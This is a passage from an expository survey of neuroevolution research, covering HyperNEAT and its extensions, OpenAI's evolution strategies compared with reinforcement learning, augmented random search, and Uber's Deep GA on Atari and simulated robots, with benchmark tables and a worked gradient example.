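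Clune and colleagues then combined the two kinds of encoding in a method called HybrID. HybrID first runs HyperNEAT to find a regular pattern, then copies the generated weights into a direct encoding, where evolution can change them one at a time. The method matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and outperformed it on problems with some irregularity.

In the original HybrID, a person had to choose when to switch. In *Improving HybrID*, Helms and Clune tested two versions that remove this choice. One switches automatically when fitness stops improving. The other evolves both parts together: the CPPN generates each weight, and a directly encoded number corrects it. Each version beat the original on some types of problem. But the direct part needs one number per connection, which brings back the large search space that HyperNEAT was designed to avoid, a minor problem for a network with 800 connections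 but a serious one for a network with nine million.

Clune and colleagues suggested that in nature, the genome may supply only the regular pattern, which learning during an animal's lifetime then refines. Experiments on handwritten digits fit that suggestion. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) reports that HyperNEAT alone had difficulty classifying the digits in MNIST, a standard set of small images. It worked better when it generated the early layers, which extract features from the image, and backpropagation trained the network to classify those features. *Convolution by Evolution* (2016) cites a result in which HyperNEAT alone, applied to a five-layer image network called LeNet-5, reached 50% accuracy after 2,500 generations, where guessing would give 10%. Backpropagation had trained LeNet-5 to about 99% in the 1990s.

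### Sixty-one Atari games

Evolutionary methods have a better chance on video games, because games provide no labelled answers for backpropagation to use directly. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) tested four algorithms on 61 Atari 2600 games. Two of them, a conventional genetic algorithm and CMA-ES, evolved only the weights of a fixed network. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of weight changes have tended to help. The other two algorithms were NEAT and HyperNEAT.

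The team also varied the networks' input. For the object version, people had played each game beforehand, saved pictures of the cars, ghosts and other objects, and sorted them into classes. The network received a map of where each class appeared. In the pixel version, it received a shrunken screen in eight colours, with 336 positions for each colour, or 2,688 inputs. The pixel version was the more general test because it required no manual preparation for each game.

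Direct encodings worked best with the compact object maps, and HyperNEAT was the method that scaled to raw pixels. This is consistent with the benefit of an indirect encoding growing with the number of weights. A game screen also has a natural geometry, in which a ghost needs similar processing whether it is on the left or the right, and a CPPN can express that similarity directly.

Evolved players beat the human high scores on three of the games. These were the best results then available, and Hausknecht and colleagues noted that earlier reinforcement learning methods had trouble with large inputs and rare rewards. But the games were deterministic, always starting in the same state and responding identically to the same moves, so a network could in principle score well by memorising a sequence. The researchers therefore included a third version in which the network saw only a fixed series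 of random noise. Any skill there had to come from memorisation, so they used it as a baseline for the other two versions.

### The dispute over harder problems

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT*, van den Berg and Whiteson (2013) looked for the smallest CPPN that could solve each of several tasks on which HyperNEAT had done well. No task required more than one hidden node, and the patterns of weights were trivial. When they changed the tasks to require more complex solutions, HyperNEAT failed on all the variants.

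Van den Berg and Whiteson linked HyperNEAT's failures to fracture, where the correct response changes abruptly and often between neighbouring situations. Fracture in this sense is a property of a problem, whereas Kumar and colleagues used "fractured" for a flaw inside a trained network. A smooth function such as a Gaussian gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a CPPN needs many nodes to represent many abrupt changes. Van den Berg and Whiteson found that even modest fracture required quite complex CPPNs, which were difficult to find with HyperNEAT. They regarded irregularity as an extreme form of fracture. On that view, the experiments by Clune and colleagues had understated the problem, because HyperNEAT already performs poorly on patterns that are far from random.

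Defenders of the method responded in *CPPNs Effectively Encode Fracture*. According to AnvaMiba, in *Highest Rated Comments*, a collection of posts from online question sessions, they used their own implementation and Picbreeder to dispute the negative results, which they blamed on badly chosen settings and implementation details. AnvaMiba noted that HyperNEAT is attractive because it designs a network automatically, while deep learning needs people to choose the architecture, and asked them how much of that advantage is left if HyperNEAT works only after careful adjustment of its own settings.

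Picbreeder also provides evidence for both sides. Its skulls and butterflies show that small CPPNs can represent complicated patterns with sharp boundaries. But Woolley and Stanley's failure to re-evolve them suggests that a small CPPN for a hard pattern can exist and still be nearly impossible to find by selecting for a score, as HyperNEAT normally does.

### Where to put the neurons

HyperNEAT also depends on the experimenter to define the location and role of each neuron, as *HyperENTM* explains. This is easy in checkers, where neighbouring squares can be given neighbouring coordinates, so that one rule about diagonal neighbours can apply across the whole board. If someone shuffled the coordinates, a direct encoding would do just as well as before, but HyperNEAT would need a long list of special cases instead of that one rule.

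This is why *Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior* (2016) calls the geometric layout both a strength and a weakness. Many problems have no obvious geometry. A medical record might contain an age, a blood pressure and a list of drugs, and nobody knows how far apart these should be on a grid. Even for images, the wiring people choose can make a large difference. In Tetris experiments, HyperNEAT scored about ten times as high with a shallow convolutional network, in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the board, as with a fully connected one.

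One extension lets a person describe situations geometrically, as well as positions, by giving the CPPN a fifth input that represents the current situation. The CPPN generates a different network for each value of this input, so a single CPPN could give a robot related but distinct controllers for two tasks. Again, a person has to decide which situations to distinguish and how to number them.

Evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, or ES-HyperNEAT, removes part of this burden. *Investigating Hyperparameter Optimization and Transferability for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) describes it as letting the large network's wiring evolve along with the CPPN. The method takes the hidden neurons' positions from the CPPN's pattern. Starting from a neuron with a known position, the program divides the plane into four squares and queries the CPPN for the weight of a connection to each. It divides the squares again where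 the weights differ a lot and stops where they are nearly the same, because more neurons there would add little. This concentrates neurons where the pattern has detail. The program then repeats the process from the new neurons to find more.

The experimenter still has to place the inputs and outputs, so ES-HyperNEAT does not solve the problem of the medical record. It also adds settings, such as how much variation justifies another division. The 2026 work studies how to choose these settings by automatic search and whether good settings carry over from one task to another. Such a search has to run evolution many times, and any fair estimate of the compute HyperNEAT uses should include those runs.

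### Training the small network by gradient descent

Indirect encodings don't require evolution. If the small network is differentiable, backpropagation can compute how the error depends on the large network's weights and, through them, on the small network's weights. David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le did this in 2016 and called the small network a hypernetwork. In one version, a short list of numbers describes each layer of an image classifier, and the hypernetwork turns that list into the layer's weights. Gradient descent learns the lists too, so no one has to choose coordinates by hand. The classifiers had far fewer numbers to train than ordinary ones but were somewhat less accurate.

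*Convolution by Evolution* combines the two approaches. It introduced the differentiable pattern-producing network, a CPPN whose wiring evolves while gradient descent sets its weights. The large network was a denoising autoencoder, which has to restore corrupted images. About 200 numbers were enough to generate its 157,684 weights, with accuracy comparable to that of directly trained networks more than a hundred times the size. The generated weights also approximated a convolution, in which the same small filter applies at every position in the image. People had invented convolutional networks by reasoning about vision, while this search arrived at something similar from coordinates. *Convolution by Evolution* is therefore better evidence than the eight-million-connection network that short descriptions are useful, but weaker evidence for evolution, because gradient descent set the weights.

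Similar work began in neuroscience. Anthony Zador calls the genome's limited size a genomic bottleneck and argues that it forces evolution to find general wiring rules. Zador and colleagues built an artificial version in which each neuron has a binary label, and a small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. They also trained it with gradients. For some simple tasks, they compressed the large network by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt network worked almost as well as the original before any further learning. The labels resemble a cell's molecular identity more than its position, so this approach relies less on geometry than HyperNEAT does.

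Other researchers have gone back to simulating growth, which Stanley's CPPNs had avoided. In the neural developmental programs of Elias Najarro, Shyam Sudhakaran and Sebastian Risi (2023), a network grows from a very small starting graph. Every neuron contains a copy of the same small program, which is itself a neural network. The program exchanges information with neighbouring neurons and determines whether to add a new one and how strong the connections are. Growth can respond to local conditions, and perhaps one day to damage or experience, which a single query to a CPPN cannot do. But many steps separate the genome from the finished network, so a small mutation can have effects that are hard to predict. So far the tasks have been small, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

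### How far the compression goes

Cotra's figures imply that the human genome specifies more than a hundred thousand synapses per byte. HyperNEAT can match this ratio in the worked example, but only because the large network repeats one trivial rule. At four bytes per number, the example's seven-number CPPN takes up 28 bytes and generates about nine million weights, or more than 300,000 per byte. The autoencoder had a harder task, and its description generated roughly 200 weights per byte. No one has yet demonstrated compression at the genome's ratio for a network that does something difficult.

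Other kinds of short description don't help much with this. For example, Uber's Deep GA stores a network of four million weights as a list of random seeds, but the weights those seeds produce have no regularity to exploit.

The HyperNEAT experiments with millions of connections involved simple visual patterns. The harder tests, on walking robots, handwritten digits and Atari screens, used much smaller networks or needed help from backpropagation. None of this work evolved an indirect encoding for a language model or any other network with billions of weights. The method would also suit a language model poorly in one respect, because the model's weights have to store a great many facts, and most facts are exceptions in the sense of the target-weights experiment. For example, there is no geographic pattern a CPPN could encode that would produce the capital of Australia from the capital of France.

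The genome doesn't store such facts either, but it specifies a brain that can learn them. A closer imitation would use the CPPN to generate a network that keeps learning. Adaptive HyperNEAT is a step in this direction, because its CPPN generates learning rules for the connections as well as weights. A rule might strengthen a connection whenever the neurons at both ends are active together, and the CPPN can vary such rules across the network as it does weights. Although the compact encoding makes the search space smaller, each trial takes longer because the network needs time to learn.

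## OpenAI's evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

HyperNEAT makes a search smaller by evolving a short description of a network. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI instead used a direct encoding. They changed all the weights of a game-playing network at once and used more than a thousand processors to test enough random changes. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reported that this could compete with leading reinforcement learning methods on simulated robots and Atari games. The result surprised researchers, according to *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017), because they had thought that evolution worked poorly above roughly 10,000 weights.

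### Estimating a slope from scores

Reinforcement learning researchers call the network that chooses the actions a policy. Let θ stand for its weights and F(θ) for the total reward it collects in one episode, such as a complete game. Gradient descent can't work on F directly because the program has no derivatives for the game. In addition, a tiny change to a weight often changes no action, but sometimes it flips one from "left" to "right" and the score jumps.

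Policy gradient methods get round this by randomising the actions. ES randomises the weights instead. It replaces F with a blurred version:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant σ sets the size of the changes to the weights. J is smooth even where F jumps, because a small move in θ only slightly changes the share of perturbed copies that fall on each side of the jump.

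The slope of J is easiest to derive for a single weight. J(θ) adds up F(x) × p(x) over all possible values x of the weight, where p is a bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves F(x) as it was, so only p needs differentiating. The derivative of p(x) with respect to θ is p(x) × (x − θ)/σ². Since x = θ + σε, the factor (x − θ)/σ² equals ε/σ, which gives:

slope of J = average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ

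The same formula applies to every weight in a large network, using that weight's own entry in ε. The program runs many perturbed copies of the policy, averages F × ε/σ over them, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

Suppose F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and the search starts at θ = 0 with σ = 0.1. The program tests two perturbations:

| ε | Weight tested | Score F | F × ε/σ |
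|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −8.41 | −84.1 |
| −1 | −0.1 | −9.61 | 96.1 |

The average of the last column is 6. The true derivative of F is −2(θ − 3), which is also 6 at θ = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76.

Either row alone would be a very poor estimate, because both scores are close to −9 and that shared part contains no information about which way to move. Salimans and colleagues therefore tested perturbations in pairs, ε and −ε, so that the shared part cancels, a technique called mirrored sampling.

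### Running the search on a thousand processors

When several computers share training by gradients, each normally has to send its whole gradient to the others. For a network with a million weights, that is a million numbers, or about four megabytes, at every update. ES needs far less communication because any computer with the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, can recreate the whole sequence of random numbers.

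Salimans and colleagues gave every worker the random seeds of all the others. Each worker perturbed the policy, played an episode and sent the others only its score, a single number. Every worker then used the seeds to recreate all the perturbations and compute the same update. In practice, each worker stored a large block of random numbers at the start and drew its perturbations from random positions in that block.

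Recreating the perturbations takes time too. Zhang and colleagues used a central machine to combine 10,000 perturbations of a network with 3.3 million weights, which took about 90 seconds per update. When each perturbation changed only 5,000 of the weights, combining 50,000 perturbations took 1.4 seconds. Training reached the same accuracy but used five times as many trials.

Two further changes made the search more reliable. The first replaced the scores with their ranks before computing the update. The ranks are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so scores of 10, 12, 15 and 4,000 become −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, and one lucky episode can't dominate the update. Salimans and colleagues found that this also made the search less likely to get stuck early.

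The second change, virtual batch normalisation, helped on Atari games where the perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. ES learns only if some perturbed copies score better than others. Before training, the program picks a fixed set of game screens, and it rescales the signals inside the network by the average and spread that those screens produce. This makes an untrained network more sensitive to small differences in its input, so the perturbed copies try a wider range of actions. ES was brittle without such adjustments. For the hopping and swimming robots, the team also divided each action into ten levels, since smoothly varying actions had produced too little variety.

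### Why long episodes might favour ES

A policy gradient method makes a random choice at every step of an episode, then adjusts the probability of each choice according to the total reward. In a game of 10,000 steps, most choices have little effect on the result, but each adds noise to the estimated gradient. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of the simplest policy gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. ES makes one random choice per episode, the perturbation, so the corresponding part of its variance doesn't depend on the episode's length.

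The argument assumes that the reward depends only weakly on any one action and that the two methods explore about equally, so their total rewards vary by similar amounts. It also assumes the simplest form of policy gradient. Practical methods often discount later rewards or train a second network to predict future reward. Both techniques reduce the noise from long episodes, but they can bias the gradient estimate, for example when an action's main effect comes much later.

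The team varied how often the policy chose an action in the Atari game Pong, from every frame to every fourth frame. This changes the number of decisions in a game by a factor of four. ES learned at about the same speed in each case, whereas reinforcement learning methods often need this setting to be tuned carefully.

ES has an advantage over long episodes, but it makes no use of the policy's known structure. Even when the game is a black box, backpropagation can compute exactly how each weight affects each action. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, analysed this trade-off by bounding the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy. When the search perturbs weights, their bound grows with the square of the number of weights. When it perturbs actions, the bound grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth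 power of the episode's length.

These are upper limits, derived for smooth objectives with bounded total cost, so they don't determine which method will be faster on a particular task. But experiments by Vemula and colleagues showed the same pattern. Perturbing actions worked better on one-step problems with many more weights than actions, and perturbing weights gained the advantage in robot control as episodes became longer.

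### Results on robots and Atari games

The robot tasks used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the forces at a simulated body's joints. The hardest task was making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. Salimans and colleagues trained all their policies from random weights, without pretraining, but people had designed the networks and the reward functions.

The comparison on Atari was with A3C, a reinforcement learning method from DeepMind that runs many copies of the game at once. The team used the same network design and preparation of the screen images as A3C's developers. The announcement, OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), also gave an approximate A3C time for the humanoid. Multiplying cores by hours gives the total processor time:

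| Task | Method | Processor cores | Elapsed time | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | ES | 18 | about 11 hours | about 200 |
| Humanoid | ES | 1,440 | 10 minutes | 240 |
| Humanoid | A3C | 32 | about 10 hours | about 320 |
| One Atari game | ES | 720 | about 1 hour | about 720 |
| One Atari game | A3C | 32 | 1 day | 768 |

The ten-minute training time thus came from using 80 times as many cores, and total processor time rose slightly. This is still an advantage, because few methods can use that many cores effectively. OpenAI reported that A3C was hard to spread over ordinary cloud machines because it needed so much communication, but acknowledged that more engineering might improve it.

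ES used a billion frames of each Atari game, compared with 320 million for A3C, and the team estimated that it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games. The two methods took about the same processor time because ES needs no backward pass and no second network to predict rewards, which cuts the computation per episode by roughly two thirds.

After this training, ES scored higher than A3C on 23 of the 51 games and lower on 28. The differences were often huge. ES scored 11,200 to A3C's 106 on Kangaroo, but 9.5 to A3C's 552 on Breakout. HyperNEAT's older scores still beat those of ES on some games, such as Frostbite (2,260 to 370), although Hausknecht and colleagues had used games that always started in the same state.

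The robot results varied as much. These tests compared ES with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change at each update. To match the score TRPO reached after five million simulation steps, ES needed 7.9 times as many steps as TRPO on a two-legged walker, 6.9 times as many on a one-legged hopper, and only 0.3 times as many on a simulated swimmer. On all six robots tested, ES made the first quarter of TRPO's progress in fewer steps than TRPO, so where ES needed more data overall, the extra need came later in training.

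The two kinds of randomness also led to different behaviour. Some ES humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with TRPO. ES was at a disadvantage on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key before scoring. OpenAI noted that random actions occasionally reach the key, but a network with random weights is very unlikely to.

### Gradient estimation or evolution

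Whether these results count as evidence for evolution depends on how ES works. OpenAI wrote that, despite its name, ES "has very little to do with biological evolution". One can describe it as a policy gradient method whose "action" is to choose a complete set of weights. No animal population breeds the way ES does, with only one parent at a time and each update merging thousands of candidates into the next parent. Even the worst candidates contribute, since the update moves the weights away from them.

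To measure how well ES follows the gradient, Zhang and colleagues used it to train a network with 3,274,634 weights to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a task where backpropagation can compute the true gradient. With 10,000 perturbations per update, the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9%, where 100% would mean the same direction. Yet after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which computes gradients on small random batches.

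Such a poor estimate works partly because its errors point in different directions at each update and largely cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. SGD's gradients are noisy too. The gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

The team then added random noise to SGD's gradients until they were as inaccurate as those of ES. The accuracy curve of this noisy SGD was almost identical to the ES curve, down to the small fluctuations. Using this faster substitute, they estimated that ES would match SGD on this task at a correlation of about 20%, which took roughly 274,000 perturbations per update.

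Both figures follow from the geometry of random directions. With m mirrored pairs and d weights, the expected correlation is roughly the square root of m/(m + d). If the 10,000 perturbations formed 5,000 pairs, the formula gives 3.9%. Reaching 20% requires about 273,000 perturbations, and a network with a billion weights would need about 83 million per update.

Salimans and colleagues had already argued that the number of weights can be a misleading guide to difficulty. Suppose a model receives each of its inputs twice and so has twice as many weights. The problem is no harder, and with smaller perturbations and a lower learning rate, ES behaves exactly as it did on the original. Difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in weight space that matter for the task. Perturbations in other directions make the gradient estimate less like the true gradient but do little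 harm to the score. In the Atari experiments, the larger of two networks did slightly better on average.

ES still needs far more computation than SGD on tasks with labelled answers. In the MNIST experiment, each update took 10,000 forward passes per image, while SGD took one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, ES needed more than 3,000 times the computation. OpenAI had found ES up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues did reach 99% accuracy with ES, using a much smaller network of 28,938 weights and 50,000 perturbations per update, and believed this was a first for an evolutionary method.

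The MNIST experiments used a very small σ of 0.002. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that with larger perturbations, the blurred objective J can differ a lot from the original F. Finite differences, the textbook way to estimate a slope by making tiny changes to the inputs, searches for a single point with a high score, whereas ES searches for the centre of a cloud of points with a high average score.

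In one two-dimensional example, the score is highest around the edge of a small hole and drops to zero inside it. With a large σ, which makes the cloud of samples wide, ES placed the centre of the cloud in the hole, because most of the samples still scored well. With a tiny σ, it settled on the edge, as finite differences did. In other examples, a wide cloud helped the search cross a gap with no slope but prevented it from following a path that became too narrow.

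Lehman and colleagues found the same tendency in humanoid walkers. They used ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm to train ten policies each to a score of about 6,000, then added random noise to the weights. The ES policies kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's policies were the most fragile, even though that method also relies on random mutation, so mutation and selection do not always produce this robustness. The team left open whether the robustness has practical value, such as protecting against disturbances in the environment.

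The two sets of findings are compatible. ES estimates the gradient of the blurred objective, which is close to the ordinary gradient when σ is small. When σ is large, the blurred objective rewards robustness. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* makes this relationship more precise, as does the later *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022), which explains that the ES and finite-difference estimates converge under certain conditions, but that ES is unbiased only for the blurred objective. The OpenAI experiments therefore support the claim that scores alone can train a large network. They provide little evidence about selection among competing lineages, which is closer to natural evolution. Uber's genetic algorithm tested such selection more directly later in 2017.

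### Walking without a neural network

The robot results also depended on how hard the tasks were. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each joint's force is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. They trained it with augmented random search (ARS). Like ES, ARS tests mirrored pairs of random changes and moves towards the better ones. But it uses the actual scores instead of ranks, divides each step by the spread of the scores, puts the sensor readings on a common scale, and can ignore the pairs that scored worst.

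Mania and colleagues compared the number of simulation steps, in millions, that ARS needed to reach a given score with the numbers that Salimans and colleagues had reported for ES and TRPO:

| Robot | Score to reach | ARS | ES | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 128 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 3,403 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,386 | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,830 | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

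The comparison favours ARS somewhat, because Mania and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each robot, while the OpenAI team used nearly the same settings throughout. But tuning alone doesn't easily explain the humanoid result. ARS reached the score of 6,000 in a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 16 hours of processor time, while ES took 240 hours of processor time on 1,440 processors. The best linear policy ARS found averaged 11,600, higher than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature.

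ARS did not get the best score on every task. Soft Actor-Critic, a newer gradient-based method, scored about 11,500 on the half-cheetah after ten million steps, while ARS scored 5,024.

The benchmarks had flaws. The humanoid received 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so a policy that stood still for 1,000 time steps earned almost 5,000. Some earlier researchers had treated scores of 2,500 or 5,280 as success, though a humanoid could reach or come close to those scores without walking. ARS at first found policies that stood still, and the team had to remove the bonus during training to get the robots to move.

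Results also varied greatly with the random seed. Researchers commonly reported three to six runs, but ARS needed so little computation that it could be run 100 times on each robot. It succeeded in about 70% of runs on most robots but only 20% on the two-legged walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg or moved in a swirl. Mania and colleagues added that published figures for data efficiency usually leave out the episodes spent on tuning a method's settings, so readers can't use them to judge how much data a new task would need.

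This weakens the locomotion results as evidence about large networks. If a linear policy can make the humanoid walk, training a neural network to do so doesn't show that ES can find solutions that require a neural network. The criticism doesn't directly apply to the Atari experiments, where the policy had to interpret images, though Uber's researchers soon found that plain random search also did well on a few of those games.

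### Why gradient methods remained standard

The main reason is that ES makes poorer use of its data. It reduces an entire episode to one score and ignores which actions came before which rewards. It also learns only from episodes run with perturbations of the current weights, so it discards them after every update. Some reinforcement learning methods can learn from the same recorded experience many times, as Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*. This difference matters a great deal for a physical robot, but little when a fast simulator can run on a thousand spare cores.

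Episodes of uneven length also slow ES down, because each update has to wait for the slowest worker. The OpenAI team capped episodes at, for example, twice the average length, which kept processors busy at least half the time. Allen and colleagues object that this discards information from long episodes and so biases the search. Their alternative keeps workers running and reuses results from older versions of the weights, which introduces a different bias.

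*Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that ES did worst when learning from images. With an image-processing network of about 850,000 weights, ES levelled off at a score of about 1.5 on Breakout, while DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action, reached about 30. ES reached about 4 with a smaller network that took the 128 numbers in the game's memory as input instead of the screen. The experiments were small, and both methods scored far below the published results from 2017, so these scores are better evidence of what a team with modest resources can expect than of what either method can do at its best.

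Martínez and colleagues found that PPO, a popular successor to TRPO, learned about 20 times faster than ES on the half-cheetah. But PPO failed to settle on a good policy for the hopper and the two-legged walker, where ES was slower but steadier. The team also used ES to find starting weights for the gradient methods, which sped up learning in the simple game Flappy Bird but helped little or not at all on the harder tasks.

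Random search is still useful where computation is scarcer than data. *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the energy that several algorithms used on ten Atari games. It reported that augmented random search (ARS) had superior energy and cost efficiency, and attributed this partly to steadier training.

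## The Deep GA, four million weights evolved without a gradient

OpenAI's evolution strategy merges all its candidates into one update, which works much like a noisy gradient step. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2017) tested whether ordinary selection, where some candidates have offspring and the rest die out, could also train a large network. They used a deliberately simple genetic algorithm, which they called the Deep GA, to evolve a network with more than four million weights to play Atari games. Many people had assumed that such an algorithm would fail at that size.

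### Keeping the best twenty

The search starts with 1,000 random networks. Each plays one game from the screen images, for up to 20,000 frames, and its score is its fitness. The program keeps the best 20 as parents, a rule called truncation selection. To make a child, it copies one of the 20 at random and adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.002, to every weight. It makes 1,000 children and also carries the best network over unchanged, which is called elitism. Because a high score in a single game can be luck, the ten highest scorers each play 30 more games to determine which of them is best.

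Many genetic algorithms also combine parts of two parents, but in the Deep GA every network has only one parent. Weights from different families never mix, and two families can follow different strategies for many generations. Unlike in ES, a network that scores badly has no influence on the next generation.

The Deep GA ran slightly faster than ES because it doesn't average thousands of perturbations or use virtual batch normalisation. A run of a billion game frames took about an hour on 720 processor cores. Clune, Stanley and Such (2018), in *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution*, reported that the same run took 16 hours on a 48-core desktop, or about 4 hours once graphics processors ran many different networks in one batch. Training took 7 to 10 days with DQN and about 4 days with A3C.

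### A network as a list of seeds

At four bytes per weight, 1,000 of these networks would fill about 16 gigabytes, and sending them between machines would be slow. The program instead stores each network as a list of seeds for a random number generator. The first seed produces the original random network, and each later seed produces one mutation in the line of descent. Any machine can rebuild the network by replaying the seeds in order.

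After about 300 generations, a network's list has about 300 seeds of 28 bits each. That is 1,050 bytes, about 15,000 times smaller than the roughly 16 million bytes needed to store the weights. Such and colleagues report ratios between 8,000 and 50,000 for their final Atari networks. The list grows with the number of generations, not the size of the network. But the method can't compress a network produced any other way, and rebuilding a network from its list takes a full pass over the weights for every seed.

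A seed list is short because it records only which random changes produced the network. Unlike HyperNEAT's indirect encoding, it generates weights that follow no pattern, and changing one bit of a seed replaces a mutation with an unrelated one. The search still takes place in a space of four million dimensions, and the network's only regularity comes from the convolutional layers its designers chose.

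The seeds also show how little information the scores supplied. If no parent has more than 1,000 children, 10 bits can identify the child that survived, so each seed could be 10 bits long. Over 300 generations, that is 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. Everything else in the four million weights is random noise that did no serious harm.

### Thirteen Atari games

Such and colleagues had enough computing power for 13 games. They picked five on which ES had done well, four on which it had done badly, and four more in alphabetical order. The GA, ES and A3C each used a billion frames, and DQN used 200 million. These are the scores on seven of the games:

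| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA | GA, 6 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 850 |
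| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 |

At a billion frames, DQN, ES and the GA each had the best score on three of the 13 games, and A3C had the best on four. Against each rival, the GA won six games and lost seven. It often lost by a wide margin. DQN scored seven times as much on Seaquest, and ES scored almost 17 times as much on Atlantis. Running the GA six times longer improved its score on every game. The longer runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations, so each tested roughly 350,000 to 1.8 million networks.

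The team estimated that DQN did five times as much neural network computation as the GA, because DQN needs backward passes, but that the GA used five times as many frames of data.

Several features of the comparison make the scores hard to interpret. Such and colleagues used the original DQN, although a much improved version called Rainbow already existed, reasoning that their own algorithm was just as basic. The A3C games started from positions taken from human play, a harder test than the other methods faced. Each GA score is the median of only five runs, and the published DQN, A3C and ES results had no error bars. The team also chose the GA's settings by testing 36 combinations on six of the 13 games. They called the comparison preliminary and concluded only that the methods did roughly equally well overall, each on different games.

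### Random networks that play well

On Skiing and Venture, the GA beat DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. Such and colleagues therefore checked whether the GA was doing anything more than random search. They generated random networks, without mutation or inheritance, until they had used about as many frames as the GA, and kept the best.

The GA scored higher than random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection did improve the networks. But random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six.

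One random network played Frostbite surprisingly well. In this game the player builds an igloo block by block by jumping between rows of moving ice, then must enter it to earn a large reward. The network went down four rows and back up three times, avoided the enemies, and walked straight into the finished igloo. It then did the same on a harder level, where it also collected food. Random search found this network in less than an hour, and it scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

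To test whether the network had only found a lucky sequence of moves, the team ran it in 200 games that began with short, random waits. Its median score was 3,170, so it could cope with some variation. Such a network was unusual, though, since the typical random search run reached only 1,164.

Such and colleagues concluded that good players of some games are fairly common among random networks, and that these games may be easier than the low scores of leading algorithms had suggested. They also suggested that random weights might explore well because a network with fixed weights responds the same way each time it sees the same screen. It can therefore follow a consistent strategy, while a program that adds randomness to each action tends to dither.

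The three games the GA won, Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, are also the three on which random search beat DQN. The GA did far better than random search on Frostbite, so selection mattered there, but all three wins came on games where DQN was unusually weak. Skiing and Venture belong to a group of ten Atari games that demand hard exploration or credit for actions taken long before the reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) says that progress on this group has historically been slow. The paper's own agent, which learns by gradients, has the best results on the group among agents that learn from a single stream of play.

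### Slow progress at walking

The GA did much worse at making the simulated humanoid walk. This task used a smaller network, with about 167,000 weights, and a larger population of 12,500 networks, each making five attempts per generation. The GA needed about 1,500 generations, or some 94 million attempts, to pass a score of 6,000. ES passed it in about 100 generations. The GA took about 15 times as long as ES and produced a slightly worse walker.

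Such and colleagues could not explain this. Genetic algorithms had evolved walking robots before, although with networks of at most 1,560 weights. They suggested adding an indirect encoding such as HyperNEAT, which had helped with four-legged robots.

Very deep networks are harder to evolve because a mutation can ruin the network by changing a few sensitive weights. The Uber team therefore calculated how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs and mutated the sensitive weights less. *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution* (Stanley and Clune, 2017) reports that these "safe mutations" evolved networks of more than 100 layers, a depth at which ordinary mutation did not work. The calculation uses derivatives of the outputs, though not of the error, so evolution at this depth still depended on a kind of gradient.

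### Rewards that lead into dead ends

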